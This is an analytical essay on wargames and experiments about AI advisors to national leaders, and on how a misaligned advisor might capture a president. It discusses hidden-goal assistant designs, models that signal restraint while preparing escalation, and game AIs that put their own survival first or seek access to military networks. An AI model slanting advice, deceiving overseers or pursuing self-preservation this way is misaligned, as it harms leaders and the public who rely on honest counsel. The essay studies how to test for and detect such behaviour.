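According to *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System*, all six players consulted their assistants often and were generally receptive to the recommendations. They asked for facts and explanations, had the assistants compare courses of action, and used them to draft their own proposals. In a survey afterwards, three-quarters said the assistant had helped them or their team reach their goals, and the same share said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number,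 so most likely four players answered and three of them agreed with each statement.

The players' willingness to consult the assistants is some evidence of reliance, the first step in the claim about capture. More worryingly, the chat logs show that only one player explicitly asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning, and that player had far more experience than the others in writing prompts. Organisers of other games could use the number of such requests as a simple measure of how carefully leaders check advice.

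One exchange suggests what slanted advice might look like. A player asked the tactician about Ukraine, and it covered both short-term and long-term considerations but ended by directing attention to Ukraine's immediate role. The answer reflected the persona although the question had not called for it. This player had picked the tactician and knew its leaning, whereas a president with a misaligned advisor would not know the advisor's leaning.

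When players resisted the assistants, their behaviour suggested that they found the answers too long and detailed. Some ran to more than 1,000 words. A busy president may therefore be less open to the long, fast replies that worked for the AIs in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

An earlier test used Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. Several participants treated it as a search engine, and some became frustrated when it didn't work well as one. The model also kept leaning towards diplomatic negotiation when its persona called for something else. Organisers who want a neutral advisor should check for such leanings before the game, because a model can have a slant that isn't in its instructions.

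The article reports no comparison with players without an assistant, so the game shows that people found the advice useful, but not how it changed their decisions.

Snow Globe, the software described in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), could support a closer test. A person can lead a team whose other members are models. Each member makes a recommendation, and the leader combines the recommendations into one decision. The members can have different personas or run on different models, and the software can give each player a separate, incomplete record of events. Organisers could therefore place one advisor with a hidden aim among several honest ones.

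Hogan and Brennen also tested whether personas affect the outcome. Models played the leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, which wanted the same province. Doves were instructed to avoid war at all costs, and hawks to put national aims first even if that meant war. Fighting broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 with two hawks. A model also generated the results of the leaders' plans, so the counts reflect a model's predictions of how such a crisis unfolds. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities.

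### A model in place of the leaders

In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a simulated crisis over Taiwan with two versions of the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, the second-ranking officials who prepare recommendations for the president's top advisors. Nine people, including former officials, formed one committee, and GPT-4 played all nine members of the other. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately.

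*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports how two committees responded to a simulated crisis over three turns of about 40 minutes each. The crisis starts when an American destroyer loses power near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese vessels surround it.

| Stage | Human committee | GPT-4 committee |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ships surround the destroyer | Reach it, using lethal force if necessary | Use force only in defence and start high-level talks |
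| China threatens trade routes, and cyberattacks hit Taiwan | Prepare to escort merchant ships, and disrupt Chinese jamming with a deniable cyber operation | Strengthen cyber defences, increase diplomatic pressure and sanction some commanders |
| China stops electronics exports and moves troops close to the Kinmen and Matsu islands | Impose sweeping sanctions, start escorts if the blockade continues, and defend Taiwan's main island but not the small ones | Raise military readiness near the islands, condemn China and look for other suppliers |
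| China's last move | Backs down | Invades the small islands and keeps up the blockade |

The people playing China thought the human committee was more willing to fight than GPT-4, even though the committee had privately decided not to defend the small islands and GPT-4 had just recommended preparing a rapid response there. GPT-4 apparently changed course too late to alter their impression of it.

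One game is not enough to show that cautious AI advice invites aggression. The China players were Americans, and the organisers did not fully separate them from the human committee's discussions. They could hear determined people talk, while GPT-4 gave them lists. That difference alone might explain why the human committee seemed more serious.

The game also could not test whether GPT-4 would have persuaded a president, because its rules assumed that the president adopted every recommendation and that officials carried it out faithfully. In the debrief, however, members of the human committee said they would probably have considered ideas like GPT-4's, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. GPT-4 had proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian preparations and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda, none of which the committee had considered. Government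 teams in Intelligence Rising were also short of workable proposals.

GPT-4's reliability as a staff member was less impressive. In the first turn, the organisers asked it to rank the goals of all nine officials, but it did so for only four, and at the start of the second turn it did so for none. It also kept the safety of American personnel as its first priority throughout, even after the destroyer was moving again, while the human committee turned to longer-term aims.

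#### An AI-played Russia

In November 2025, the same institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchors in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model's instructions gave weights to Russian goals and institutions, penalised escalation, and required a single national decision each turn.

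In *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), when Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began deniable underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others urged restraint for fear of losing the public argument.

Here an AI's moves did affect what human officials argued about, even though they knew it was their opponent. The AI invented a legal framework for the Russian presence, and the attachés had to debate how to answer a plausible claim with no real basis. Latvia's attaché noticed that the 1974 convention on safety at sea, which the AI had cited, does not provide for the safety zone it claimed. A president who heard the same claim from her own advisor would have less reason to question it, and might have no one in the room who knew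 the treaty.

The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the AI's behaviour coherent and often recognisable, but too rational. The AI never made nuclear threats, used direct messages between heads of state to apply pressure, or overreacted. The experts expected more volatility from the Kremlin, where avoiding humiliation can matter more than avoiding material losses.

Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions. They gave Vladimir Putin's government the greatest weight but treated it as an institution, and did not mention his tolerance for risk or how he behaves in a crisis. The penalty on escalation also encouraged caution. Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader. Until that is tested, it will be unclear how much of the problem comes from the model.

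This weakness matters a great deal when a model plays a president receiving AI advice. A manipulative advisor would exploit a president's vanity and fear of humiliation. If the simulated president has neither, she may be hard to manipulate, and the organisers may wrongly conclude that a real president would be too.

#### Simulated teams and human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger comparison, in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams played the same game as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the game, an American carrier group meets Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team advises the president on when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese crew members, and the team plans a response. The two moves offer 21 possible actions.

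A single model wrote a whole team's conversation and then gave the team's choices. The researchers simulated 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the humans did. The count was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so greater capability did not bring the models closer to human behaviour.

Simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when they were instructed to discuss the matter until they reached an agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". It would badly weaken a game about capture, because nobody on the president's staff would challenge the AI's advice.

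The models also failed to reflect differences between players. Changing the team members' backgrounds had no significant effect, and neither did describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or everyone as an aggressive sociopath.

That seems to contradict the results for Snow Globe's hawks and doves, but the instructions were quite different. The hawks and doves were leaders with explicit orders about whether to accept war, while Lamparth and colleagues described people's characters and left the model to work out what such people would do. A model may be far better at following a stated goal than at inferring a decision from a personality. Organisers who want a model to play a proud or frightened president should therefore first check that the description changes the president's choices.

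Small changes to the briefing had effects that would be undesirable in a real advisor. Adding the president's priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. Those priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Having the models simulate a longer discussion before choosing also made their choices more aggressive.

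GPT-4 was more cautious than people in the George Mason game, whereas Lamparth and colleagues found that simulated teams could be more aggressive than human ones. Both games involved a crisis near Taiwan in 2026. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues deserves more weight because it has many more teams, but the disagreement suggests that whether AI advisors are hawkish or cautious depends on their instructions and the options they can choose from.

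### Models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts what the opponent will do, and chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Both sides commit at the same time. Occasionally the software replaces a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that made the move is told it was an accident.

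The models sometimes signalled restraint while preparing to escalate. Their threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Under pressure they sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur.

Deadlines greatly changed how often the models won. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games against the other models when there was no time limit, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none of its games to winning 75 per cent. Anyone testing a model for the advisor's role should include the time pressure it will face in the game, since its behaviour without a deadline may not predict its behaviour under one.

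Payne's simulation involves no human leader, so it shows deception between models but provides little evidence about whether a person would be deceived. Its separation of signal from action would still be useful in a game about advice. The advisor model could privately write down what it expects each option to lead to before it speaks to the president, and the organisers could later compare those notes with its advice. A mismatch would be good evidence of slanted advice, but a match would be weaker evidence that the advice was honest, because a model's written reasoning may not be what determines its choice.

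*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to advice, because the models recommend a course of action to a particular state. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the state and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The 76 scenarios about escalation offer five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

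In those scenarios, the Chinese model ERNIE recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8 per cent of the time, and GLM, also Chinese, did so 23 per cent of the time. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended actual use most often, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers also told them that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible.

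The models' answers were often inconsistent. When asked the same question five times with the options in random order, the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On about a third, fewer than four of the five answers agreed. A president in a single run might therefore act on advice that the same model would not give if asked again. To guard against this, organisers could put the main question to the model 20 times before the game and publish the spread of answers.

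In the benchmark, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their choices about escalation, but no pair did on whether a state should build nuclear weapons. A president who checks one model's advice against another's may therefore get a different opinion on escalation but learn little new about whether to build nuclear weapons.

### Telling people that the advice comes from an AI

Survey experiments leave out most of the politics, but they measure human decisions. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two such experiments on how AI affects the choices of American national security experts in a crisis. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought an accident that killed American troops deserved more retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if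 it involved only human operators.

If that hesitation carries over to leaders, it would hinder an AI advisor trying to start a war and help one trying to keep the president from acting. But the experiments concern AI that analyses intelligence, and people might react differently to an AI that argues for a decision. The experiments also appeared shortly before ChatGPT came out, so the experts had far less experience of AI than officials have now.

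*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025 and the others in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could revise their answer. The advisor was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

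Cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations, and the other participants after 23 per cent. The cadets switched slightly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, but the difference was not statistically significant. They switched nearly twice as often when the source had supposedly been extensively tested.

The advisor's reputation mattered much more to these cadets than whether it was an AI. Relying on reputation is sensible as long as the tests behind that reputation measure the right thing, but the companies' safety tests in the Optimal China game did not.

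After adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong about one of the easier images, compared with 18 per cent for the others. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, though the experiment can't establish the cause.

They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure probably overstates their distrust. It rests on 516 trials, almost exactly the number expected if it included every easier image on which a cadet received AI advice. If so, the analysis counted many cadets as rejecting the advice when they had simply kept a first answer that was already correct.

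The 8 per cent figure may be too low for a real advisor. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the cadets' task the advice was wrong about half the time, so no source could earn their trust. A president might receive a year of excellent advice before the AI first made a recommendation that served its own aims. She would also face questions whose answers, unlike the identity of an aircraft, she could not check against a guide.

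Experts who have considered how an AI advisor would affect a leader's meetings worry that staff might defer to it. To explore how AI might affect decisions at the highest levels of government, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, designed a hypothetical crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. An analyst might hesitate to contradict an AI that others consider all-knowing, and one Carnegie expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but a game could test it by comparing how often the president's staff object to advice from an AI and to advice from a person.

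Some researchers are making the advice more realistic. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) uses a close replica of an AI system for military targeting instead of a sentence in a questionnaire. However, targeting officers choose among options within a policy that somebody else has set, whereas a leader captured by an AI advisor would be setting the policy.

### The missing game with a hidden goal

None of these games and experiments both gives a model advisor a hidden goal and measures how a human leader's decisions change. The Snow Globe players knew their assistants' personas, and the errors given to the cadets didn't serve anyone's goal. Such a test is the one most needed to evaluate the claim about capture, and it may exist elsewhere.

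Rebholz (2025) comes somewhat closer. In this economic experiment, 107 people competed by setting prices with advice from an algorithm, and some of the advice favoured the high prices that sellers could charge if they colluded. That advice was consistently biased in one direction, as a misaligned advisor's would be. But higher prices gave the algorithm no power, and no participant played a head of government.

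Jaffer and Jones propose a game between two human councils, only one of which has an AI assistant. This would show how AI advice changes decisions, but a difference could mean only that the advice was good. Adding a third council, whose assistant has a secret aim, would help to distinguish good advice from advice that serves that aim. Suppose all three councils must decide whether to connect an AI to military networks, and the secret aim is to get the connection approved. Comparing the council without an assistant to the one with an honest assistant would show the effect of ordinary AI advice, and comparing the two councils with assistants would show what the secret aim adds. As with a value draw, the organisers could warn both councils with assistants that theirs may have aims of its own, without saying which one does.

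The AI Futures Project's planned online game might let a person play the president alone with a model. This would be cheaper to run than a game with a full council, but a lone player would probably be easier to influence than a council.

In either design, the model may refuse the secret instruction or follow it so clumsily that everybody notices. To check for this, the organisers could ask readers to go through the logs, without knowing which assistant had the instruction, and say what each one seemed to favour. If the readers can't tell the honest advice from the slanted advice, either the slant was too subtle for them or there was none. The organisers would then have to compare the options each assistant recommended before they could treat an unmoved president as evidence of good judgement.

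## How far players stand for a real advisor and a real leader

Suppose the person playing the AI persuades the person playing the president to connect the AI to military networks, and the notes show that the president's player had meant to refuse. Both players are volunteers who have never done the jobs they were playing, and nobody has ever done the AI's job. Anyone who treats the run as a sign of what could happen in a real government has to ask how the players differ from the people and systems they stand for, and whether each difference made capture easier or harder.

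Nobody seems to have measured these differences in a game about AI advice. They also skew results in different directions, so no simple correction is possible. But organisers can reduce some of them, and others affect only part of a run.

### A person in place of the AI

Adler could not plan like the superintelligence his character was becoming, so in this respect games understate what an AI could do. But they may not set a lower limit on an AI's influence, because the president in a game may be much easier to persuade than a real one. An ordinary person winning over the game's president in an afternoon therefore doesn't show that a superhuman AI could win over a real president.

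The gap between the player and the AI also widens as the game goes on. A capable person may be a fair match for the AI in the opening rounds, but by the last round the AI has improved several times over. Early events therefore deserve more weight than later ones, when the facilitator has to be generous to make up for abilities the player lacks.

A human playing the AI also has some advantages that an AI might not. He sits across the table from the president, sees her hesitate, and may have chatted with her over coffee. She may find it awkward to keep refusing him. These advantages would make the AI seem more influential than it would be, and organisers can remove most of them by having the AI player type from another room.

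Players may also misrepresent an AI's goals. Adler's character put its own survival first, which any person can understand and act on. A real AI might instead want something odd that its training happened to reward, and a player given such a goal would probably turn it into something more familiar, like ambition. An AI with strange goals might give itself away sooner than an ambitious human would, but it might also want things that no president thinks to protect. It is therefore hard to say whether this error makes exercises overstate or understate the threat.

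### A volunteer in place of the president

Leader players may defer to the AI because they think the story requires it, or refuse because they expect it to betray them. These expectations can make the danger look larger or smaller in a game than it is. A real president would hold them less strongly, because her AI would have spent months helping with speeches and briefings.

One remedy is for organisers to invite people to a game about something else, such as a blockade of Taiwan in which each government happens to have an AI advisor, and explain the real purpose in the debrief. This involves some deception, so participants should be free to withdraw their results. It would also work only once or twice with the same circle of people.

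#### Time

A 30-minute round may represent three months. A president who spent only one hour a week on AI would spend 13 hours on it in that time, 26 times as long as the player has. Over those months she could also sleep on a decision, ask for a second report or wait for events to prove the advice wrong. Players are easier to rush because they have so little time.

Compressing time also hurts the advisor, since half an hour leaves little time to earn trust. The two effects may roughly cancel, or one may be much larger than the other. Compression matters least when the real decision would also be rushed. A two-hour crisis meeting in a game, like those in RAND's Day After AGI exercises, is close to the length of a real one.

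#### Staff and law

In most of these games, the president works with one or two people. A real president has lawyers, intelligence analysts and officers who have to sign the orders, and a legislature controls the money. Each of them can delay or stop a bad decision. Games with a small cast therefore probably overstate how quickly an AI could turn a president's agreement into actual power.

The best reply is that the people around a leader protect her only if they judge independently. Suppose ten officials review a slanted report, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the slant. If they work separately, the chance that at least one notices is about 89 per cent. If all ten rely on the same AI's summary, and either all see the problem or none does, the chance is still 20 per cent. *AI 2027* comes close to the second case, since the same AI advises nearly everyone. A game can represent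 this by telling the chief of staff which facts reached him through the AI.

#### Careers and rivals

A minister who approves a disaster may lose his job, a risk players don't face. This should make real leaders more cautious than players, especially about handing authority to something new. Political rivals give leaders another reason for caution, since an opposition party would be eager to accuse the president of letting a computer run the country.

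But fear of blame can also make advice harder to refuse. If the AI recommends a strike on a rival's data centres and the president declines, she will have to explain her decision if an attack follows. If she accepts and the strike goes badly, she can say that she followed the best analysis available. Players rarely feel this pressure unless the organisers create it, for example by having the press question the president about advice she rejected.

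#### Presidents of different parties

Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American citizens struggle to switch quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. This matters in a game that spans several elections, because a new president would bring her own staff and might distrust whatever her predecessor relied on. If the same player continues with the same habits, the player's trust in the AI carries over to the new president, and the game overstates how long the AI's influence would last. Organisers could have a different participant take over after the election, preferably someone who has not been listening to the AI.

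Company roles are harder to play than the president's. Avin and colleagues found that many participants had at least some idea of what an American president cares about and can do, but that this was not true of technology chief executives or heads of AI labs. In a game about capture, the president often depends on the company to report its test results. If the player running the company doesn't know what a lab would test for, the president may get a worse or a clearer warning than she would in reality. A former lab employee in that role would probably help more than another expert on the presidency.

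Players take on their roles to some extent. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes an earlier experiment in which people read identical papers about a legal dispute. Those told beforehand that they represented the complainant gave different estimates of a fair judgment from those told they represented the defendant. But players' own backgrounds still affect how they play. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) gives the example of RAND's games of the 1950s, in which mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and social scientists held back.

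### What role-play has predicted

The best evidence that role-play can help predict what real people do, despite so many mismatches, comes from Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. Green was a forecasting researcher in New Zealand at the time, and Armstrong had begun similar experiments earlier and supplied much of the data.

Green's first comparison used descriptions of six real disputes that few participants were likely to recognise. Each role-player read about a dispute and one role in it. The players then met in character and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Afterwards they picked the matching decision from a printed list or, if they had not finished, the one they thought the group would have reached. Other people only read about the dispute and picked the most likely decision from the same list. Nearly all the role-players were students, and none of the people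 judging alone had special knowledge of the disputes.

Averaged over the six disputes, the role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64 per cent of the time. People using their own judgement were right 28 per cent of the time, about the same as picking at random. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, were right 37 per cent of the time.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes and dropped one in which only one side had been present. The table shows how often each method was right.

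| Dispute | Random choice | Unaided judgement | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17% | 5% | 29% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 60% |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 75% |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 90% |
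| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 62% |

Role-play did better than unaided judgement in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries.

The water dispute comes closest to a game about national leaders. In 1975 Syria began filling the reservoir behind a new dam, which cut the flow of the Euphrates into Iraq. Both countries moved troops to the border, and Saudi Arabia called the parties together. Iraq could declare war or bomb the dam, or Syria could release more water. Nine of ten groups of students arrived at what the two military dictatorships did. These students had no staff, no careers at stake and no army, so large differences between players and leaders do not always make a prediction wrong.

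In one session on the steel dispute, Green asked "natural leaders" and people good with numbers to come forward, and gave them roles that suited them. Five of the eight groups cast this way matched the real decision, compared with five of the nine whose members he had assigned at random. The samples are tiny, but they give no reason to think that a president needs to be played by a natural leader.

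Experience may have changed how people negotiated. In the nurses' dispute, students usually settled within an hour. Green also had two groups that included union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither group had reached agreement after an hour and a half, though both then named the correct decision as the one they expected. If amateurs settle faster than professionals in general, a game with amateur leaders may make it look too easy for an AI to close a deal. Two groups are too few to establish that, but organisers could test it by running the same negotiation with former officials and with students.

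#### Criticisms

Much of the published argument is about whether Green treated game theory fairly. Some commentators suggested that game theorists are better suited to certain kinds of conflict, so he later added three of the kinds they seemed to prefer, but role-play still did better. In his reply, *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) argued that the commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argued that the biases in the design favoured the game theorists, but he was not a neutral judge because some of the data were his.

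Other limits matter more for games about AI. Role-players chose from a short list that included the real decision, while a president in a tabletop exercise can do almost anything. With three options, even random guessing would pick the real decision a third of the time. In an open-ended game about the Euphrates, Syria might have offered electricity from the dam, or there might have been a coup in Baghdad.

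The role-players in some disputes also spent longer on the problem than the people judging alone, and they talked it over. The extra time and discussion might explain part of their advantage, but probably only a small part, because game theorists who took longer did no better and Green found no sign elsewhere that collaboration improved forecasts. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) reported similar accuracy, 60 per cent, for novices who played roles and interacted in nine conflicts.

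With an average accuracy of 62 per cent, nearly four runs in ten were still wrong, and in the takeover dispute six in ten were. A single surprising run is therefore weak evidence, but it can be a mistake to dismiss it too quickly. Green recounts how Contact, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival companies before a market reform. Their behaviour in the role-play contradicted what they believed about the market, so they ignored the result. A manager later said that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened, and that they had suffered for ignoring it.

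#### A role that nobody has held

In 2002 Wright, another forecasting researcher, proposed an explanation for why students can reproduce the decisions of nurses, team owners and dictators. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post, summarises it. Wright suggested that everyone has been in conflicts and seen how they end, but people who read about a dispute over steel plants don't see that this experience is relevant until they are arguing about it themselves. He offered this as a hypothesis and wanted studies of whether older people, who have more such experience, predict better.

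If he is right, role-play should work best where ordinary experience resembles the real situation. That is partly true for whoever plays the president in a game about AI advice. Most people know what it is like to depend on an expert whose work they can't check, such as a mechanic or a surgeon, and some have been misled by one. They know less about depending on an advisor that also talks to all their colleagues and to the other side.

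Players have no experience of being an AI, but they do have experience of persuading people, so the game may predict fairly well what a clever human lobbyist would do in the AI's position. That is useful if *AI 2027* is right that lobbying would be enough, but less useful if real AIs use methods that don't occur to people. The blog post also describes a review by Bolger and Wright of 20 studies of expert judgement, which found good performance in only 6. They concluded that performance depends on whether the task falls within the experts' experience and on whether people can learn to do it well. Predicting a misaligned AI's behaviour is outside anyone's experience for now, and perhaps people can't learn to do it well either, since nobody gets feedback from a case that has not occurred.

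Researchers could still use Green's method to test how well players stand in for real leaders. They would disguise a dozen historical cases in which a leader's advisor had interests of their own, have groups play them, and compare the leader players' decisions with the real ones. If players followed the advisor much more often than the historical leaders did, that would suggest that the games exaggerate how easily advisors capture leaders. Some of the cases would need to be ones in which the leader saw through the advisor and refused, because if every historical leader had followed the advisor, players who were too gullible would look accurate.

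### The argument inside RAND

Wargamers were arguing about stand-in players and invented crises long before AI advisors became a concern. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts on the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games through RAND's internal mail in 1964. Levine still thought the issues mattered when he republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

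Levine worried that playing through one scenario makes it feel more real than the ones nobody played, so that players see a plausible story as a probable one. He also objected to what he called "ersatz history", meaning events that depart a long way from the present, and "ersatz people", meaning players who don't share the traits of those they represent. He thought the two together biased games enough to spoil them even as a source of hypotheses. He expected readers to take game results as evidence whether or not they deserved it, especially if a report worded them as policy conclusions.

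All three worries apply to games about AI advice. The history is invented, a volunteer plays the president, and readers can easily mistake a sentence such as "the AI took over in most runs" for a probability. Levine's point about hypotheses is more unusual, because people who admit that games prove little usually still defend them as a source of ideas.

Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, defended games because they can do things a person working alone cannot. He used "game" to mean an exercise with at least two separate centres of decision, neither with full access to the other's planning or information. People separated in this way misread each other's signals, bluff and bargain. An analyst working alone can't produce a real misunderstanding because he knows what both sides meant.

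By this definition, many exercises about AI advisors are only partly games, or not games at all. If the AI player sits at the table and hears everything the president tells her chief of staff, the AI and the president are not separate in Schelling's sense. A committee of officials who discuss a prepared crisis among themselves has no second centre of decision. His defence best fits an exercise in which the president and the AI each know things the other doesn't and have to guess the rest.

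Schelling also thought that games could show how obvious something is. He compared this to a drawing with a hidden face. The person who drew it can't tell how hard the face is to find, because he always sees it, so he has to show the picture to someone else. The same problem arises with slanted advice, because an organiser who has written a misleading report for the AI to deliver can't reliably judge whether it would fool anyone.

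Players who have read *AI 2027* already know that the advisor may slant its advice, so their failures to notice a slant are stronger evidence than their successes. If they miss it, people who aren't looking for it will probably miss it too, but if they find it, an organiser learns little about whether a president with no reason to look would do the same.

Schelling later gave a more general reason for playing. He wrote in 1987 that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to him, as Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) recounts. Other players can think of them. Games about AI have turned up some ideas this way, but people can also find them without playing. A reader of *AI 2027* thought of strategies that the project's AI players had apparently missed.

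Jones answered the charge of invented history more practically. He proposed starting from current news and adding only future equipment. Many quarrels between countries last for years, so a game set three or four years ahead could keep them and still be plausible. He said he could think of worse procedures, such as fighting the last war again, though he did not claim that such games were perfect.

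His method works well when new equipment changes what governments can do, but less well for an AI advisor, which also takes part in deciding what to do. Organisers can still follow part of his advice by keeping the real leaders, laws and disputes of the day and changing as little as possible beyond the AI. Each further change makes the result depend more on what the scenario's writers made up.

Schelling and Levine disagree less than they appear to, because Schelling's argument about misunderstanding requires separate players with separate information but doesn't require them to resemble presidents. Levine's objection to stand-in players weakens counts of how often presidents give in much more than it weakens Schelling's argument. It also weakens tests of whether a trick is obvious, since an intelligence officer might spot one that a student would miss. A run can therefore reveal possible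 mistakes without reliably showing how common they would be.

RAND colleagues who ran games at the time made a more modest claim. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) compared the decisions and escalation in three gaming experiments with those in real crises. They concluded that such games could help planners anticipate, at a moderate cost, what decision-makers would need in a crisis. Similarly, a game about AI advice could help planners learn what a president would ask for before she trusted the AI. That result depends less on who plays the president than a count of captures does.

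Using real officials would answer only part of Levine's objection. In the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*, Jacquelyn Schneider describes American decision-makers who played crisis games after the Cuban Missile Crisis and often referred to what they had learned from that crisis. Today's officials have no comparable experience of an AI advisor turning against them, so even they would have to draw on something else.

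### Leaders who already consult AI

Real leaders do consult AI, though the documented uses are modest. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he used AI services quite often, if only for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether his government should think the opposite. The Guardian reported that he used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and that his colleagues also used AI in their daily work. His spokesman said he did not share sensitive information with these services.

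Earlier that year, New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain records of how Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had used ChatGPT. He asked it why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on. His department said that his use of ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials.

These cases support a weak form of the first step in the claim about capture. Nobody had to push either man to use an AI, and neither seems to have waited for a system built for governments. Game designers can therefore reasonably brief the president that she already consults a chatbot, but telling her that she depends on it for decisions about war would go far beyond these two cases.

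Kristersson described the AI as a second opinion, which suggests that it competed with his staff rather than replacing them. Hearing two views could protect a leader. It could also give a misaligned AI an opening, since a leader who asks whether to do the opposite of what her staff propose invites the AI to disagree with them. A game could test this by having the chief of staff advise first in some runs and the AI first in others.

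When Kyle asked ChatGPT about businesses, he was consulting an interested party, as the players were when they questioned Adler's AI. A company that sells AI has a stake in what a minister believes about why firms don't buy it. There is no sign that ChatGPT slanted its answer, and neither the records nor Kristersson's remarks establish that an answer changed a decision.

Kristersson's admission drew criticism in Sweden, including from AI researchers who warned that he might become overconfident in the technology. Few of the games described so far penalize the president politically for being seen to consult an AI, which probably makes it too easy for players to rely on one openly. Similar criticism may lead some real leaders to keep consulting an AI but stop mentioning it, and then neither their rivals nor their own staff would know which advice to check.

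## What a series of games can establish

One run can show that something might happen. Finding out how often it happens, or what makes it more likely, requires a series of games planned from the start for comparison. Readers tend to draw conclusions before that has been done. In March 2025, for example, Axios wrote that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm among many observers" about a race to adopt unsafe AI. The project's published evidence consists mostly of the impressions of three facilitators who had also designed the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask readers to keep that in mind.

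### What kind of knowledge a game produces

Rubel (2006) writes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that a wargame can usually offer only "indicative" knowledge of what might happen and which causes might lead to which effects. Rubel, who headed wargaming at the U.S. Naval War College, allows some exceptions. In one homeland security game, a state agency learned that federal help would not arrive unless it made a formal request. Similarly, a single run of a game about AI advice could be enough to reveal that nobody in the room has the authority to disconnect an AI from a military network.

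Rubel is much more wary of counting. He describes a military organisation that pooled the results of many games and gave more weight to whatever came up most often. Most of these results were comments by senior experts who attended game after game, so one person's opinion could look like a trend. Counting events can also mislead. In his example, several ships of one type sink in two different games. The umpires in the first were testing the ship's defences, but those in the second sank ships on purpose to see how the staff would report the losses. Similarly, an AI takeover in a teaching session where the facilitator wanted players to experience one shouldn't be added to a takeover in a game where the president was free to refuse.

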